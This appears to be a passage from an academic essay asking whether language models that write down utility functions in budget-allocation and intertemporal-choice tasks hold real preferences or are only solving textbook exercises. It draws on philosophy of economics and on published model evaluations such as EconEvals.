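Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers confuse predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A model can do the first two without identifying what caused the decision. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, one of Wang's examples, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to write reasoning traces that help predict people's choices between gambles. Wang accepts that such traces may suggest good hypotheses. But a model that mentions loss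 aversion in a trace might only be repeating the field's usual vocabulary.

Wang would credit an explanation only if researchers specified what it is supposed to track, ruled out systems that merely rationalize, used evidence suited to that target, and limited their claims to the tasks and populations they tested.

Wang is writing about models that explain human decisions, where even a trace that faithfully records the model's own computation may be wrong about the person. This problem disappears when a model explains its own allocation, because its computation is the thing to be explained. The other requirements carry over well. "I'll assume log utility" could reflect an attitude to risk, an equal-split rule stated formally, or a reaction to a prompt that looks like an exercise, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. Wang also wants to rule out rationalizers that reproduce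 textbook explanations or published experimental protocols, and a model trained on economics textbooks is an obvious candidate.

Common checks on traces are too weak to rule out that the model chose the allocation before writing the derivation. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested whether models usually keep the same answer when they reason, whether another model can predict the answer from the trace, and whether the trace mentions planted cues. Their traces passed, and they sensibly treated the results only as "soft evidence". A log-utility trace could easily pass the first two checks even if the model had decided on 50/50 in advance. Such a model would probably give the same answer with and without reasoning.

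One objection to Wang is that people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable too. In one well-known experiment, people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly swapped. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat verbal reports as data to be checked. Defenders of traces could make a stronger argument, that a researcher can rewrite a model's reasoning before it answers and see what changes, which no one can do with a person's private deliberation. If a model passed this trace-editing test, that would show only that the function named in its trace determined its split on those budgets.

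### How a function is used and why it is chosen

If a model passed every version of the trace-editing test, its trace would be good evidence of how it uses a utility function once it has named one, but could still reveal nothing about why it names log utility without intervention. Many traces may give no reason at all. When a trace does include one, such as "log utility is standard", a separate test is needed to check whether that reason led to the choice. The researcher could stop the model before it names a function, change the stated reason, and see whether it still picks log utility. If it does, the original reason probably didn't lead to the choice.

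*Thought Branches* suggests restarting a model many times from different points in its trace to see how the answers vary. In a budget task, the researcher would restart it just before it names a function. If log utility appears in all 100 restarts, the prompt, the preceding text or the model's training had already fixed the choice, and the rest of the trace can't show which. If some restarts produce log utility and others expected payoff, the function used in any one run depends partly on chance. The model could then change functions from round to round, lowering its CCEI, even if every trace faithfully records how it reached that round's split.

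## Whether a self-imposed utility function expresses a preference

Suppose a model's trace is faithful, and the model wrote "I'll assume log utility", solved for the best split, and answered 50-50 because of that solution. The model may prefer moderate gambles, or it may only have solved a textbook exercise. Which description fits depends partly on what a preference is, which economists have debated since the end of the nineteenth century.

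### Preference as a pattern in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without mentioning utility. He assumed only that someone who picks one batch of goods over another doesn't also pick the second over the first. Afriat's theorem and GARP belong to the same tradition. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes such tools from the much stronger claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. An experimenter can use GARP without accepting that claim.

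According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that two theories that predict the same choices are really one theory. On this view, the reasoning trace is irrelevant, and a model that solves for log utility in every round has the same preference as one that just halves its points.

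Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a better reason for ignoring the chooser's psychology. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and researchers have also fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are just redescriptions of choices, the theory covers any consistent chooser, however it chooses.

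One objection is that choices mislead us when we don't know what the chooser believes. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. We shouldn't conclude that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi. Thoma accepts the point and argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that economists must describe the options as the chooser understands them, while still treating the preference itself as a matter of what the chooser chooses.

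If a language model takes itself to be dividing money, its 50-50 splits are a pattern of choices between payoffs. If it takes the prompt for a homework problem, its options are possible answers, and the pattern shows only which answers it gives to such problems. So even someone who ignores the reasoning trace when identifying the preference may need it to find out what the model thought it was choosing between.

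Another objection is that a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. "The model split its points evenly because it prefers moderate gambles" would then mean that it split them evenly because that is how it splits them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one pattern, without citing a cause. This reply helps if the pattern is broad, for example if a taste for moderate gambles also covered the model's investment advice and its plans for risky projects. A pattern that covers only 25 budget splits restates them without explaining them.

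### Preference as a mental attitude

Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of one outcome above another that takes into account everything the chooser considers relevant. The ranking need not be wise or careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim. Dietrich and List define preferences more broadly as states that motivate action, whereas beliefs represent the world. Their main argument is that the best theories in economics treat preferences as distinct from choices, and that scientists normally accept the existence of unobservable things, such as electrons, that their best theories require.

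On this account, how the model reached its answer matters. Milton Friedman defended the opposite view with the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of mechanics before each one, although he doesn't. Friedman argued that economists can treat utility maximization as the same kind of as-if assumption, justified by how well it predicts.

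When a model writes down log utility and solves for the maximum, a faithful trace can show how it got from log utility to 50-50 without showing that it ranks payoffs the way log utility does. Similarly, if a billiard player worked out the equations on paper before every shot, they would describe how he found the angle but not why he wanted that ball in that pocket.

The written function may instead be only a supposition. When a math problem begins "suppose x is 3", the solver uses the premise without believing it. A solver can likewise use a utility function for one calculation and then drop it. Someone who actually ranked payoffs by log utility would also rank them that way in other decisions. At rates of 1 and 0.5, the log-utility split gives an even chance of $50 or $25, which pays $37.50 on average but is worth about $35.36 under log utility. Such a person would therefore choose a sure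 $36 over the gamble.

Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, makes this question harder. The sentence "I'll assume log utility" steers the answer for the rest of the trace, so a generous functionalist might count it as a very short-lived preference. Dietrich and List make only the weaker claim that playing the role is a sign of a mental state. Preferences also normally guide many kinds of decision, so a premise confined to one calculation plays only a small part of the role.

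Thoma doubts that people have the attitudes this account requires. If someone drinks coffee most mornings but tea before a stressful meeting, a consistent ranking must cover options as specific as coffee on a morning without a meeting. People seldom form attitudes that precise. By contrast, the utility function ½ ln x_A + ½ ln x_B ranks every possible pair of positive payoffs. The model can therefore write down the kind of detailed ranking that people lack, but we still can't tell whether it holds that ranking as an attitude.

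Beck replies that functionalists, like Thoma, can leave open which mechanisms produce choices, since different mechanisms can play the same role. If so, one theory can cover rats, people and language models while still treating preferences as causes of choice.

Anyone who treats preferences as attitudes can use the trace as evidence, though the doubts about whether traces are faithful still apply. Dietrich and List see no reason to limit economists to evidence from choices when people's own reports are available. Schipper, replying to Gul and Pesendorfer, goes further, arguing that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

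### Preference as a disposition

In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both accounts and argues that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, which can have different causes. Suppose Tony once got sick from a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt a gut reaction, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and by the third time refusing had become a habit. On this view, he had the same preference all three times.

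By the same reasoning, solving for log utility, halving the points out of habit, and leaning toward moderate gambles for no stated reason could be three ways of arriving at the same preference.

Guala also applies the idea to groups. Vince prefers the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, so their family spends half of every vacation in each. An economist would say that mountains and sea are perfect complements in the family's utility function, though no one in the family has that preference. The preference belongs to the family and comes from a rule. Guala extends the account to robots too, and Hausman has since conceded that treating preferences as mental attitudes works only for human preferences. On Guala's account, a language model's preference could therefore come from a formula.

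It is hard to tell from a model's choices which disposition it has. Tony and Vincent both eat at Bella Napoli, but Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Vesuvio and believes it is closed. Two models could likewise both answer 50-50, one because it weighs the payoffs that way and the other because it believes the user wants the textbook answer. Their answers would differ only if their beliefs about the user changed.

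A disposition can also be real but very narrow. A model might be disposed to split the points evenly when the prompt looks like a homework problem, but it would be strange to call that an attitude to risk. Naming a disposition also doesn't explain much. Guala recalls Molière's joke about explaining why opium makes people sleepy by citing its sleep-inducing power, and saying that a model answered 50-50 because it is disposed to is just as uninformative.

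### Preference as the best interpretation of behavior

Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them explains its behavior well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses this view and a rival, bibliotechnism, on which language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and printing presses. If bibliotechnism is right, a model that writes "I'll assume log utility" isn't expressing an attitude of its own, just as a photocopier isn't expressing love when it copies a love letter.

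Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism up to a point, since even new text can inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. But they argue that it has trouble with cases where models use new names to refer to new things, which beliefs, desires and intentions would explain. They stress that, for an interpretationist, very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and they don't claim that models are conscious. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look beyond fit with behavior to a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

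An interpretation has to make sense of a model's behavior as a whole, and this seems to count against a taste for moderate gambles. Suppose the model also ignores air resistance when a physics problem doesn't mention it, and picks an interest rate when a finance problem leaves one out. Wanting to give a good answer would explain all of this, while a taste for moderate gambles would explain only the budget splits. Wanting to give a good answer also fits better with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o answered much the same whether it was choosing for itself or predicting someone else's choice. The case for a taste for moderate gambles would be much stronger if the model showed the same caution while running a company's servers, a task that doesn't resemble a textbook problem.

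### The exercise argument

The case against calling the function a preference goes like this:

1. A preference between outcomes explains a choice by how the chooser ranks those outcomes.
2. The model assumed a utility function in order to make the question answerable.
3. With different wording, the model would have assumed a different function.
4. So the allocation does not show how the model ranks the payoffs.

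Gul and Pesendorfer would reject the argument's first step, because they don't think a preference has to explain a choice by anything inside the chooser. Guala would accept that preferences explain choices, but not that the explanation has to involve a mental ranking. Both replies have a drawback. However we define "preference", we need one that extends beyond the splits if we want to know whether a model that split its points evenly would also be cautious with a user's savings.

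When a trace opens with "No objective is given", it is hard to dispute that the model needed some function to get an answer. But that explains only why it assumed a function, not why it assumed log utility. A preference could explain that choice. People also often work out what they want only when someone asks. A diner who has never thought about whether they prefer trout or salmon can look at the menu, choose the trout, and really prefer it.

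The argument depends mostly on the claim about wording. No published study appears to have tested whether rewording a budget task changes the function a reasoning model assumes, but there is a related result for people. *A Sceptic's Comment on the Study of Economics*, a 2006 paper by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, describes a survey in which students imagined helping to run a company that could raise its profits by firing workers. Students who saw a formula giving profit as a function of the number of workers were much more likely to recommend the number that maximized profit than students who saw a table of the profits expected at several staffing levels.

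The formula didn't require the students to maximize profit, and the trade-off between profits and jobs was the same in both versions. A natural explanation is that a formula looks like a problem with a correct answer, and students who started calculating stopped thinking about the people they were firing. A budget task full of exchange rates could easily have the same effect on a model.

Rubinstein's result shows that the formula version was a poor way to find out the students' views about firing people, but it doesn't show that they had no views. Likewise, if the exercise argument is right, the allocation doesn't show a ranking of the payoffs, but the model could still have one. Dietrich and List accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of inferring "it doesn't exist" from "we can't observe it", and using the exercise argument to prove that models have no preferences would be a similar mistake.

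A model whose choices change with the wording of a prompt may still have a preference. A coffee drinker who switches to tea before a stressful meeting hasn't stopped liking coffee. Similarly, if a prompt adds that the money is for someone's rent, a model that switches from maximizing expected payoff to equalizing payoffs may be responding sensibly to a new fact. To support the argument that the model is only doing a textbook exercise, a rewording has to change how the task looks without changing anything the model could reasonably care about, for example by replacing "points" with "tokens" or removing the equations.

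### The expression argument

The case for calling the function a preference starts from the same open task:

1. The task left the weighing of outcomes to the model.
2. Many utility functions would have fitted the task.
3. The model settled on one of them, and does so reliably.
4. A reliable way of weighing outcomes is what a preference is.
5. So the model expressed a preference.

Chen and colleagues' prompt asks for the allocation the model likes most, which leaves the weighing up to the model, but the model may not read it that way. Physics students know to ignore air resistance unless the problem mentions it, and they would be surprised to hear that the teacher had left the choice to them. A model might likewise treat log utility as an unstated instruction and not see that it has a choice.

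Many utility functions fit the task, and they lead to very different splits. This rules out one deflationary reading, that the model simply worked out the only possible answer.

It is not known whether models reliably settle on one function, and consistency within a conversation does not imply consistency across conversations. A model that can see its earlier answers might use log utility in all 25 rounds of one conversation and expected payoff in every round of the next. Both runs would get a perfect CCEI. It would be more natural to say that the model picked a premise each time and stuck to it than that its attitude to risk changed completely between the two conversations.

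The weakest claim is that a reliable way of weighing outcomes is a preference, because people follow conventions reliably too. British drivers keep to the left, but few of them think the left side of the road is better, and they switch without regret when they drive in France. Conventions can also govern how people weigh outcomes. An accountant who always discounts future costs at the rate set by the tax authority weighs present against future outcomes consistently for years, but we can't infer from this how patient the accountant is.

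Guala's account comes closest to supporting the claim, but even on that account, only the right disposition counts as the preference. The accountant is disposed to apply the official rate. To show a preference for present over future money, the accountant would have to keep discounting at that rate when the rules no longer required it.

The exercise and expression arguments imply opposite results when the task is reworded. If a model keeps using log utility through superficial changes to the task, the exercise argument loses its main support. If the function changes each time, the expression argument fails because the model has no consistent choice of function. Consistent use could still reflect a learned convention, though. Economics textbooks use log utility in many kinds of problems, so a model that had learned the convention would also apply it under many wordings.

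### A preference about answering well

An intermediate position is that the model's choices may express a preference about giving a good answer rather than about the payoffs.

Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples by size fits both choices. The guest would choose a larger apple at home but is being polite, so the choices still reveal a preference about manners.

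A model that writes "assume log utility" might be doing something similar. It could be ranking answers, perhaps placing a worked solution above a guess and a standard assumption above an unusual one. GPT-5.2's financial advice changed under Choukhmane and colleagues' academic prompt, which is at least consistent with this.

This position seems the most plausible of the three for a trace in which the model begins by noting that no objective is given. It can explain why the model fills the gap, why it uses a textbook function, and why it might use another one for a different audience. But it is easy to apply too broadly, because almost anything a language model writes could count as an attempt to answer well. To be informative, the position must rule something out. It should predict that the model's choice of function depends on cues about what the asker wants, and that once those cues are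 fixed, changing what is at stake makes no difference unless a good answer would have to reflect that change.

A preference for answering well is also compatible with a preference about payoffs, just as Sen's guest can be polite and like large apples. If the model is asked what it likes most, a good answer would presumably report honestly what it likes, if it likes anything. Both preferences would then lead to the same allocation.

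We can find out about the guest and the apples by looking at what the guest does at home. It is hard to say what the equivalent of home would be for a language model, because nearly everything it does is a response to somebody's prompt. Even a model that works alone for days on a software project is carrying out a task it was given. The single-token choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* leave no room for a written derivation, but they are also answers to a researcher's question.

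### A student, a fund manager and a saver

People also use utility functions and rules that may or may not be their own, and their cases are easier to judge.

Suppose an economics exam question gives a budget and some prices and asks for the best bundle, but omits the utility function. A student writes "assume Cobb-Douglas with equal weights", solves the problem, and gets full marks. Nobody would use this answer to predict what the student buys outside the exam, because the student made the assumption as a sensible way to get a good grade.

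Even for people who identify preferences with choices, it is debatable whether a student who writes down a bundle in the exam has chosen it, because the student never receives the goods. Choi and colleagues paid their Berkeley subjects, so those subjects' splits had consequences. A model asked to split 50 dollars receives nothing, so it is closer to the student than to the Berkeley subjects.

A model that imposes a utility function might be judging what is good for the user, rather than expressing its own taste for gambles or merely doing an exercise. Suppose a fund manager's mandate is to keep half of a client's money in stocks and half in bonds. If the manager does this with perfect consistency for twenty years, while keeping all of their own savings in stocks, the trades are evidence of the mandate and perhaps of the manager's professionalism. But if the mandate said only "invest prudently"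 and the manager chose an even split for every client, that choice would be evidence of the manager's judgment about what is good for other people.

A utility function that a model took from a textbook because it was easy to solve could come to express the model's own preference, as a borrowed rule can for a person. For example, a saver reads in a magazine that people should hold half stocks and half bonds, and adopts the rule because it is simple. When stocks crash, the saver sells bonds and buys stocks to restore the balance. When a friend argues that young people should hold more stocks, the saver thinks it over and keeps the rule. By then the rule expresses what the saver wants, even though the saver first adopted it for convenience.

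| | Pattern in choices | Mental attitude | Disposition | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Only if exam answers count as choosing goods | About grades | Appears only in exams | Wants a good grade |
| Fund manager with a fixed mandate | Yes, in the trades made for the client | About doing the job | Belongs to the fund | Wants to follow the mandate |
| Saver | Yes | About the savings | Yes, and it lasts | Wants a balanced portfolio |

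The saver follows the rule even when nobody is asking and has kept it through a loss and a counterargument, whereas the student used the assumption only for a ten-minute calculation. The published evidence doesn't show a language model treating a utility function the way the saver treats the rule, so the student is the better comparison for now. That could change with a model that has lasting memory and manages a real budget for months, since it could repeatedly encounter its own earlier assumption and either keep it or drop it.

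It is less clear what the saver prefers. Most of Halevy and Mayraz's subjects chose to invest by rule. They had a preference, but it may have been for a way of choosing rather than for particular payoffs. The saver, too, may have no opinion about any two payoffs beyond what the rule implies.

A language model could also prefer one way of deciding over another. If it could either pick an allocation directly or write down a standard utility function and maximize it, and it regularly chose the second, that would be some evidence that it prefers that procedure. The choice would not reveal the model's attitude to risk. Halevy and Mayraz could observe this kind of preference in people because they let subjects choose between the two methods, but the usual budget task for language models doesn't offer that choice.

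### Whether the model has anything to gain or lose

Even if a model has a preference, it doesn't follow that satisfying it would be good for the model. The most direct way to support that further claim is with a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which someone's life goes better when they get what they want and worse when they don't.

Defining welfare in terms of preferences is controversial even for people, and Hausman criticizes attempts to do so. Someone may vote for a tax that will cost them money and be pleased when it passes, although it leaves them worse off. Someone else may want a green paste, get it, and immediately regret it because it turns out to be wasabi. Defenders usually respond by counting only some desires, such as those about one's own life or those a person would still have if better informed.

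Suppose a preference is just a pattern in choices, and satisfying a preference benefits whoever has it. Then a spreadsheet that always divides a budget in half would gain as much from an even split as a model with log utility that makes the same choices, which is absurd. A pattern in choices is therefore not enough to establish whose interests count. Gul and Pesendorfer favor judging economic outcomes by revealed preferences, but they assume that the preferences belong to people.

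Guala's account has a similar problem, because it applies to committees and jellyfish. In one of Guala's examples, a hiring committee votes on its candidates two at a time, and the majority prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. The committee would have preferred someone else no matter who got the job, but it would make no sense to feel sorry for the committee itself, as distinct from its members. So a disposition to choose is useful for explaining behavior, but it isn't enough for something to have welfare.

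If very simple creatures can have desires under interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald allow, a desire-satisfaction theorist must either accept that these creatures have welfare or hold that welfare requires something more. The usual candidate is the capacity to feel, and a budget allocation gives no evidence about whether a model has it.

A lasting attitude toward payoffs is the best candidate for a desire that could matter to the model. A typical experiment would do little to satisfy even this desire, because a model that wanted an even chance of 50 or 25 dollars would get it only if someone ran the gamble and paid out the money, and in these experiments no one does. More would be at stake for a model that controlled a real account and cared what happened to the money.

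If the function was only a premise in an exercise, the model neither gains nor loses from how the budget is split. If the model instead prefers to answer well, and preferences of that kind count toward welfare, it would gain from giving a good answer and lose from giving a bad one. Changing its 50-50 split to 60-40 before anyone read it would then be bad for the model only if 60-40 were a worse answer.

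## Experiments that could tell a preference from a solved exercise

A model that prefers moderate gambles and a model that writes down log utility just to solve the problem can give the same answers in all 25 rounds of a budget task. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something that should affect only one model's choices. Researchers have tried this in related tasks by stating the objective, comparing quick choices with reasoned ones, changing who the choice is for, and checking whether a model's apparent preferences affect its behavior elsewhere.

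### Stating the objective

A competent solver told to maximize log utility should do so whatever its own preferences, so a task that specifies the utility function measures only skill. It becomes informative about preferences when compared with an open version of the same task, which specifies no utility function. If a model solves the specified version perfectly but answers the open version erratically, bad arithmetic can't be the reason, and the model probably has neither a stable preference nor a stable convention. If its open answers are steady too, it has a stable preference, a stable convention, or both.

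Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *EconEvals* by offering 16 models a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum rose in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for one month and from $111 to $250 for five years. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time. The open version gives no interest rate, so the model has to decide how much extra money makes waiting worthwhile.

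The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits a model's choices. A model with a rate of 5 percent would take $100 now over $104 in a year, but would wait for $106. The reliability score measures how cleanly the model switches from one option to the other at that rate, with 1 for a perfect switch. The competency score is the share of correct answers when the prompt adds that the user wants choices consistent with a particular rate, between 1 and 20 percent. The sums offered in this test are just above and just below the point of indifference at that rate.

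| Model | Litmus score | Competency | Reliability | Rate at 1 month / 6 months / 1 year / 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 12.2 / 11.1 / 9.9 / 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 12.1 / 6.3 / 6.1 / 8.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 8.4 / 5.9 / 5.8 / 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 6.6 / 5.9 / 4.4 / 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 6.6 / 6.9 / 5.7 / 9.0% |
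| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5.8 / 5.2 / 5.1 / 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | not tested | 0.75 | 12.4 / 4.8 / 7.3 / 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 4.8 / 3.8 / 5.2 / 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 6.8 / 5.2 / 5.3 / 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 24.8 / 12.4 / 12.0 / 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 12.7 / 6.4 / 5.7 / 6.0% |
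| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 5.8 / 4.3 / 3.3 / 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.1 / 4.1 / 3.7 / 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4.4 / 4.1 / 3.4 / 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 5.4 / 5.2 / 4.7 / 4.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 8.4 / 5.7 / 6.4 / 5.6% |

GPT-5 chose the most consistently of the models in the table. It followed stated rates perfectly, switched almost cleanly in the open version, and used nearly the same rate at every delay. If we assume continuous compounding, as in the specified version, it began to wait at about $100.45 for a month, $104.80 for a year and $128 for five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed stated rates just as well, but its open choices were less patient and fit a single rate less closely, partly because its rate fell so much as the delay grew. Its reliability was at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately.

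These scores show that recent models don't answer open questions about waiting at random. But the scores don't distinguish a preference from a solved exercise, because a model that always filled in the same rate when the question omitted it would also score close to 1.

In a second task from the same study, the model's choice of objective was unstable. The model assigns jobs to four workers over 30 rounds and has two goals, to maximize the company's revenue and to keep the workers' pay equal. The prompt doesn't rank the goals, and equal pay costs about 30 percent of the highest possible revenue. Given either goal alone, Claude 4.1 Opus pursued it well, with a competency score of 0.97. Given both, its reliability was only 0.65, and every run leaned clearly toward one goal or the other, scoring below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from equality (0) to revenue (1).

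In a budget-allocation task, a model could switch in this way between conversations and still have a perfect CCEI within each one. Its choices can also be stable for only one kind of tradeoff. GPT-5's reliability was 0.98 for waiting but 0.77 for revenue against equal pay.

### Patience or a borrowed market rate

GPT-5's 4.9 percent looks much like an ordinary interest rate. US short-term rates stayed above 5 percent for more than a year in 2023 and 2024, and 5 percent is a common figure in textbook problems. Someone who can save and borrow at 5 percent should wait a year for any sum above $105 rather than take $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the later payment if they want money sooner. A model that solved the problem this way, assuming a 5 percent rate, would produce results very close to GPT-5's row in the table.

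The prompt also describes the decision as "a choice for a user", so even if the rate reflects a real judgment about waiting, that judgment may be about what suits the user.

A market rate can't easily explain Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 24.8 percent at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model may be allowing for the cost of switching to the later payment. A fixed cost of about $1.35 plus a 9 percent rate roughly fits the results. It would reproduce the model's switching points at one month and come within about a dollar at five years, but it would put the one-year switching point at $111 instead of $113.

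The paper quotes one of the model's explanations, from the single trial in 20 in which it took $100 now over $105 in a month. The model wrote that cash in hand can pay for an emergency, while a later payment might never arrive, because the payer could default or the user could forget to claim it. It added that for most users $5 isn't worth the trouble of waiting, and that it didn't know the user's "specific financial cushion". This sounds more like a judgment about the user's interests than a textbook calculation. But the prompt had asked for reasoning, so the text is an explanation given on request, not a hidden trace. It is also poor evidence about the model's usual reasons, because the model made the opposite choice in the other 19 trials.

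A researcher could test whether a model took a 5 percent discount rate from finance by adding that the user's savings account pays 1 percent, or 9 percent, and seeing whether the model's switching point moves with that rate. But a sensible patient person's switching point would move too, so the researcher should also try goods that nobody can save or borrow. No market rate determines whether 20 days of vacation this year are better than 21 next year. If the model still switched at around 21 days, that would suggest either patience or a very strong habit of applying 5 percent. If its answers scattered, it probably took the 5 percent from finance.

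Fish and colleagues tested one kind of rewording by giving the user one of 36 names. Across six models, the choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in implied rates, and the prompt's wording had no significant effect. This eases the concern about noise, but a question with a name in it still looks like the same finance problem, so the rate should stay the same whether it reflects a preference or a solved exercise.

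### Choosing with and without reasoning

If a written utility function expresses an attitude the model already has, the model's quick choices should imply roughly the same attitude, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the function was just an assumption.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supplies the quick choices. Its twelve models picked between two assets with a single token, and the researchers fit each model's choices with the function

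V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is an asset's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percentage points. A chooser with β = 0 cares only about the expected return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve estimates were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3.

For example, suppose one asset has an expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and a riskier one has 12 and 35. The riskier asset scores higher whenever β is below about 0.0044, so it ranks first under Qwen3-8B's fitted function and second under Ministral's.

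The researchers also measured how often an option's position decided the choice. They showed seven open models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different asset. This never happened when one asset was better in both respects. It happened in 14 percent of pairs with a real tradeoff, and in 42 percent of those that the fitted function rated about equal. The effect of adding an inferior third asset ranged from slight in Llama 3.1 8B to severe in Gemma 4.

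Wording had a larger effect on some of the smaller models. When the same figures were given in a compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, enough to switch its choice in the example above from the safer asset to the riskier one. The compact prompt also dropped the phrase "the portfolio you prefer", so the model may have read it as a different request. But Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 even under a rewording that kept the question about preference. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. A settled attitude should produce stable estimates like Gemma's, while Llama's results are closer to what we would expect from a model solving an exercise.

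An appendix to the paper reports a small initial test of whether these attitudes persist when models deliberate, using four models that explained their reasoning before choosing. The last column below divides the published position bias by the model's sensitivity to expected return, which converts the effect of an option's position into percentage points of return.

| Model | β without reasoning | β with reasoning | Value of the favored position, without / with reasoning |
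|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 4.5 / 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 3.9 / 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 2.9 / 8.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 1.0 / 1.9 points |

All four models remained risk averse, but two became less so and two more so. The changes in Llama and Ministral were smaller than those caused by rewording the prompt, so they are hard to attribute to reasoning. Position bias grew in every model, and Qwen switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Written reasoning didn't reveal a steadier underlying preference. But these are small models prompted to write out their reasoning, and a current reasoning model might behave quite differently.

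Even a clean result would need careful interpretation. If quick and reasoned choices agree, the same habit may have produced both. If they disagree, the model may have revised its preference while reasoning, as people do.

The paper's fine-tuning experiment suggests a way around this problem. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and another to be more cautious (β = 0.0045). Training adjusted the odds of choosing each asset until they matched the target function, and penalized the model for favoring a position. On pairs the models hadn't seen, the estimates of β were 0.00009 and 0.0046.

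To test whether written utility functions express attitudes, a researcher could start with models like these, whose attitudes are known. Both copies would reason through a budget-allocation task, and the researcher would compare the functions they name. If the copy that is almost indifferent to risk maximizes expected payoff and the cautious copy picks something like log utility, a written function can express an attitude that training installed without any derivation. If both write "assume log utility", the phrase doesn't come from their trained attitudes to risk. The experiment would take little compute, since the models are small and the training took less than three hours.

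An attitude installed by fine-tuning can still be the model's own, just as people get many of their preferences from parents, schools and advertising. It matters more whether the attitude guides choices outside the training task, and the researchers tested it only on more portfolios.

### Changing who the choice is for

If a model has a preference about payoffs, its choices should reflect that preference when it chooses for itself, but not when it chooses for someone whose wishes it has been given. If it is applying a textbook assumption, it should apply the same one for any recipient, unless the change in wording makes the task look like a different kind of problem.

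In an early experiment of this kind, *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 nearly the same two-account task that Chen and colleagues used. One prompt told GPT-4 to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most, and another told it to act as a recommendation system "for our valuable customers". The recommendations were slightly less consistent than the decisions, though both were more consistent than people's choices. Under both prompts, GPT-4 gave extra weight to the larger payoff, whereas people typically give extra weight to the smaller one, though its recommendations were somewhat closer to human behavior in this respect.

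GPT-4 was slightly less consistent when it made recommendations for a customer than when it made its own decisions, but the response format could explain this even if it weighed payoffs the same way in both conditions. When GPT-4 made its own decisions, it answered one round at a time and could see all its earlier answers, which makes it easier to repeat a rule. When it made recommendations, it answered all 25 rounds in a single response.

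A third condition is more informative. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 a customer's past choices, simulated from a known utility function, and asked it to recommend splits the customer would like. GPT-4 recommended safer splits to more risk-averse customers. It also began to give extra weight to the smaller payoff, but the amount didn't track the individual customer. So GPT-4 departed from its default, at least partly, once it had evidence of what the recipient wanted. This is evidence against the model mechanically applying one formula to everyone. But GPT-4 could have set its own tastes aside for the customer, or it could have had none and just been producing a good answer.

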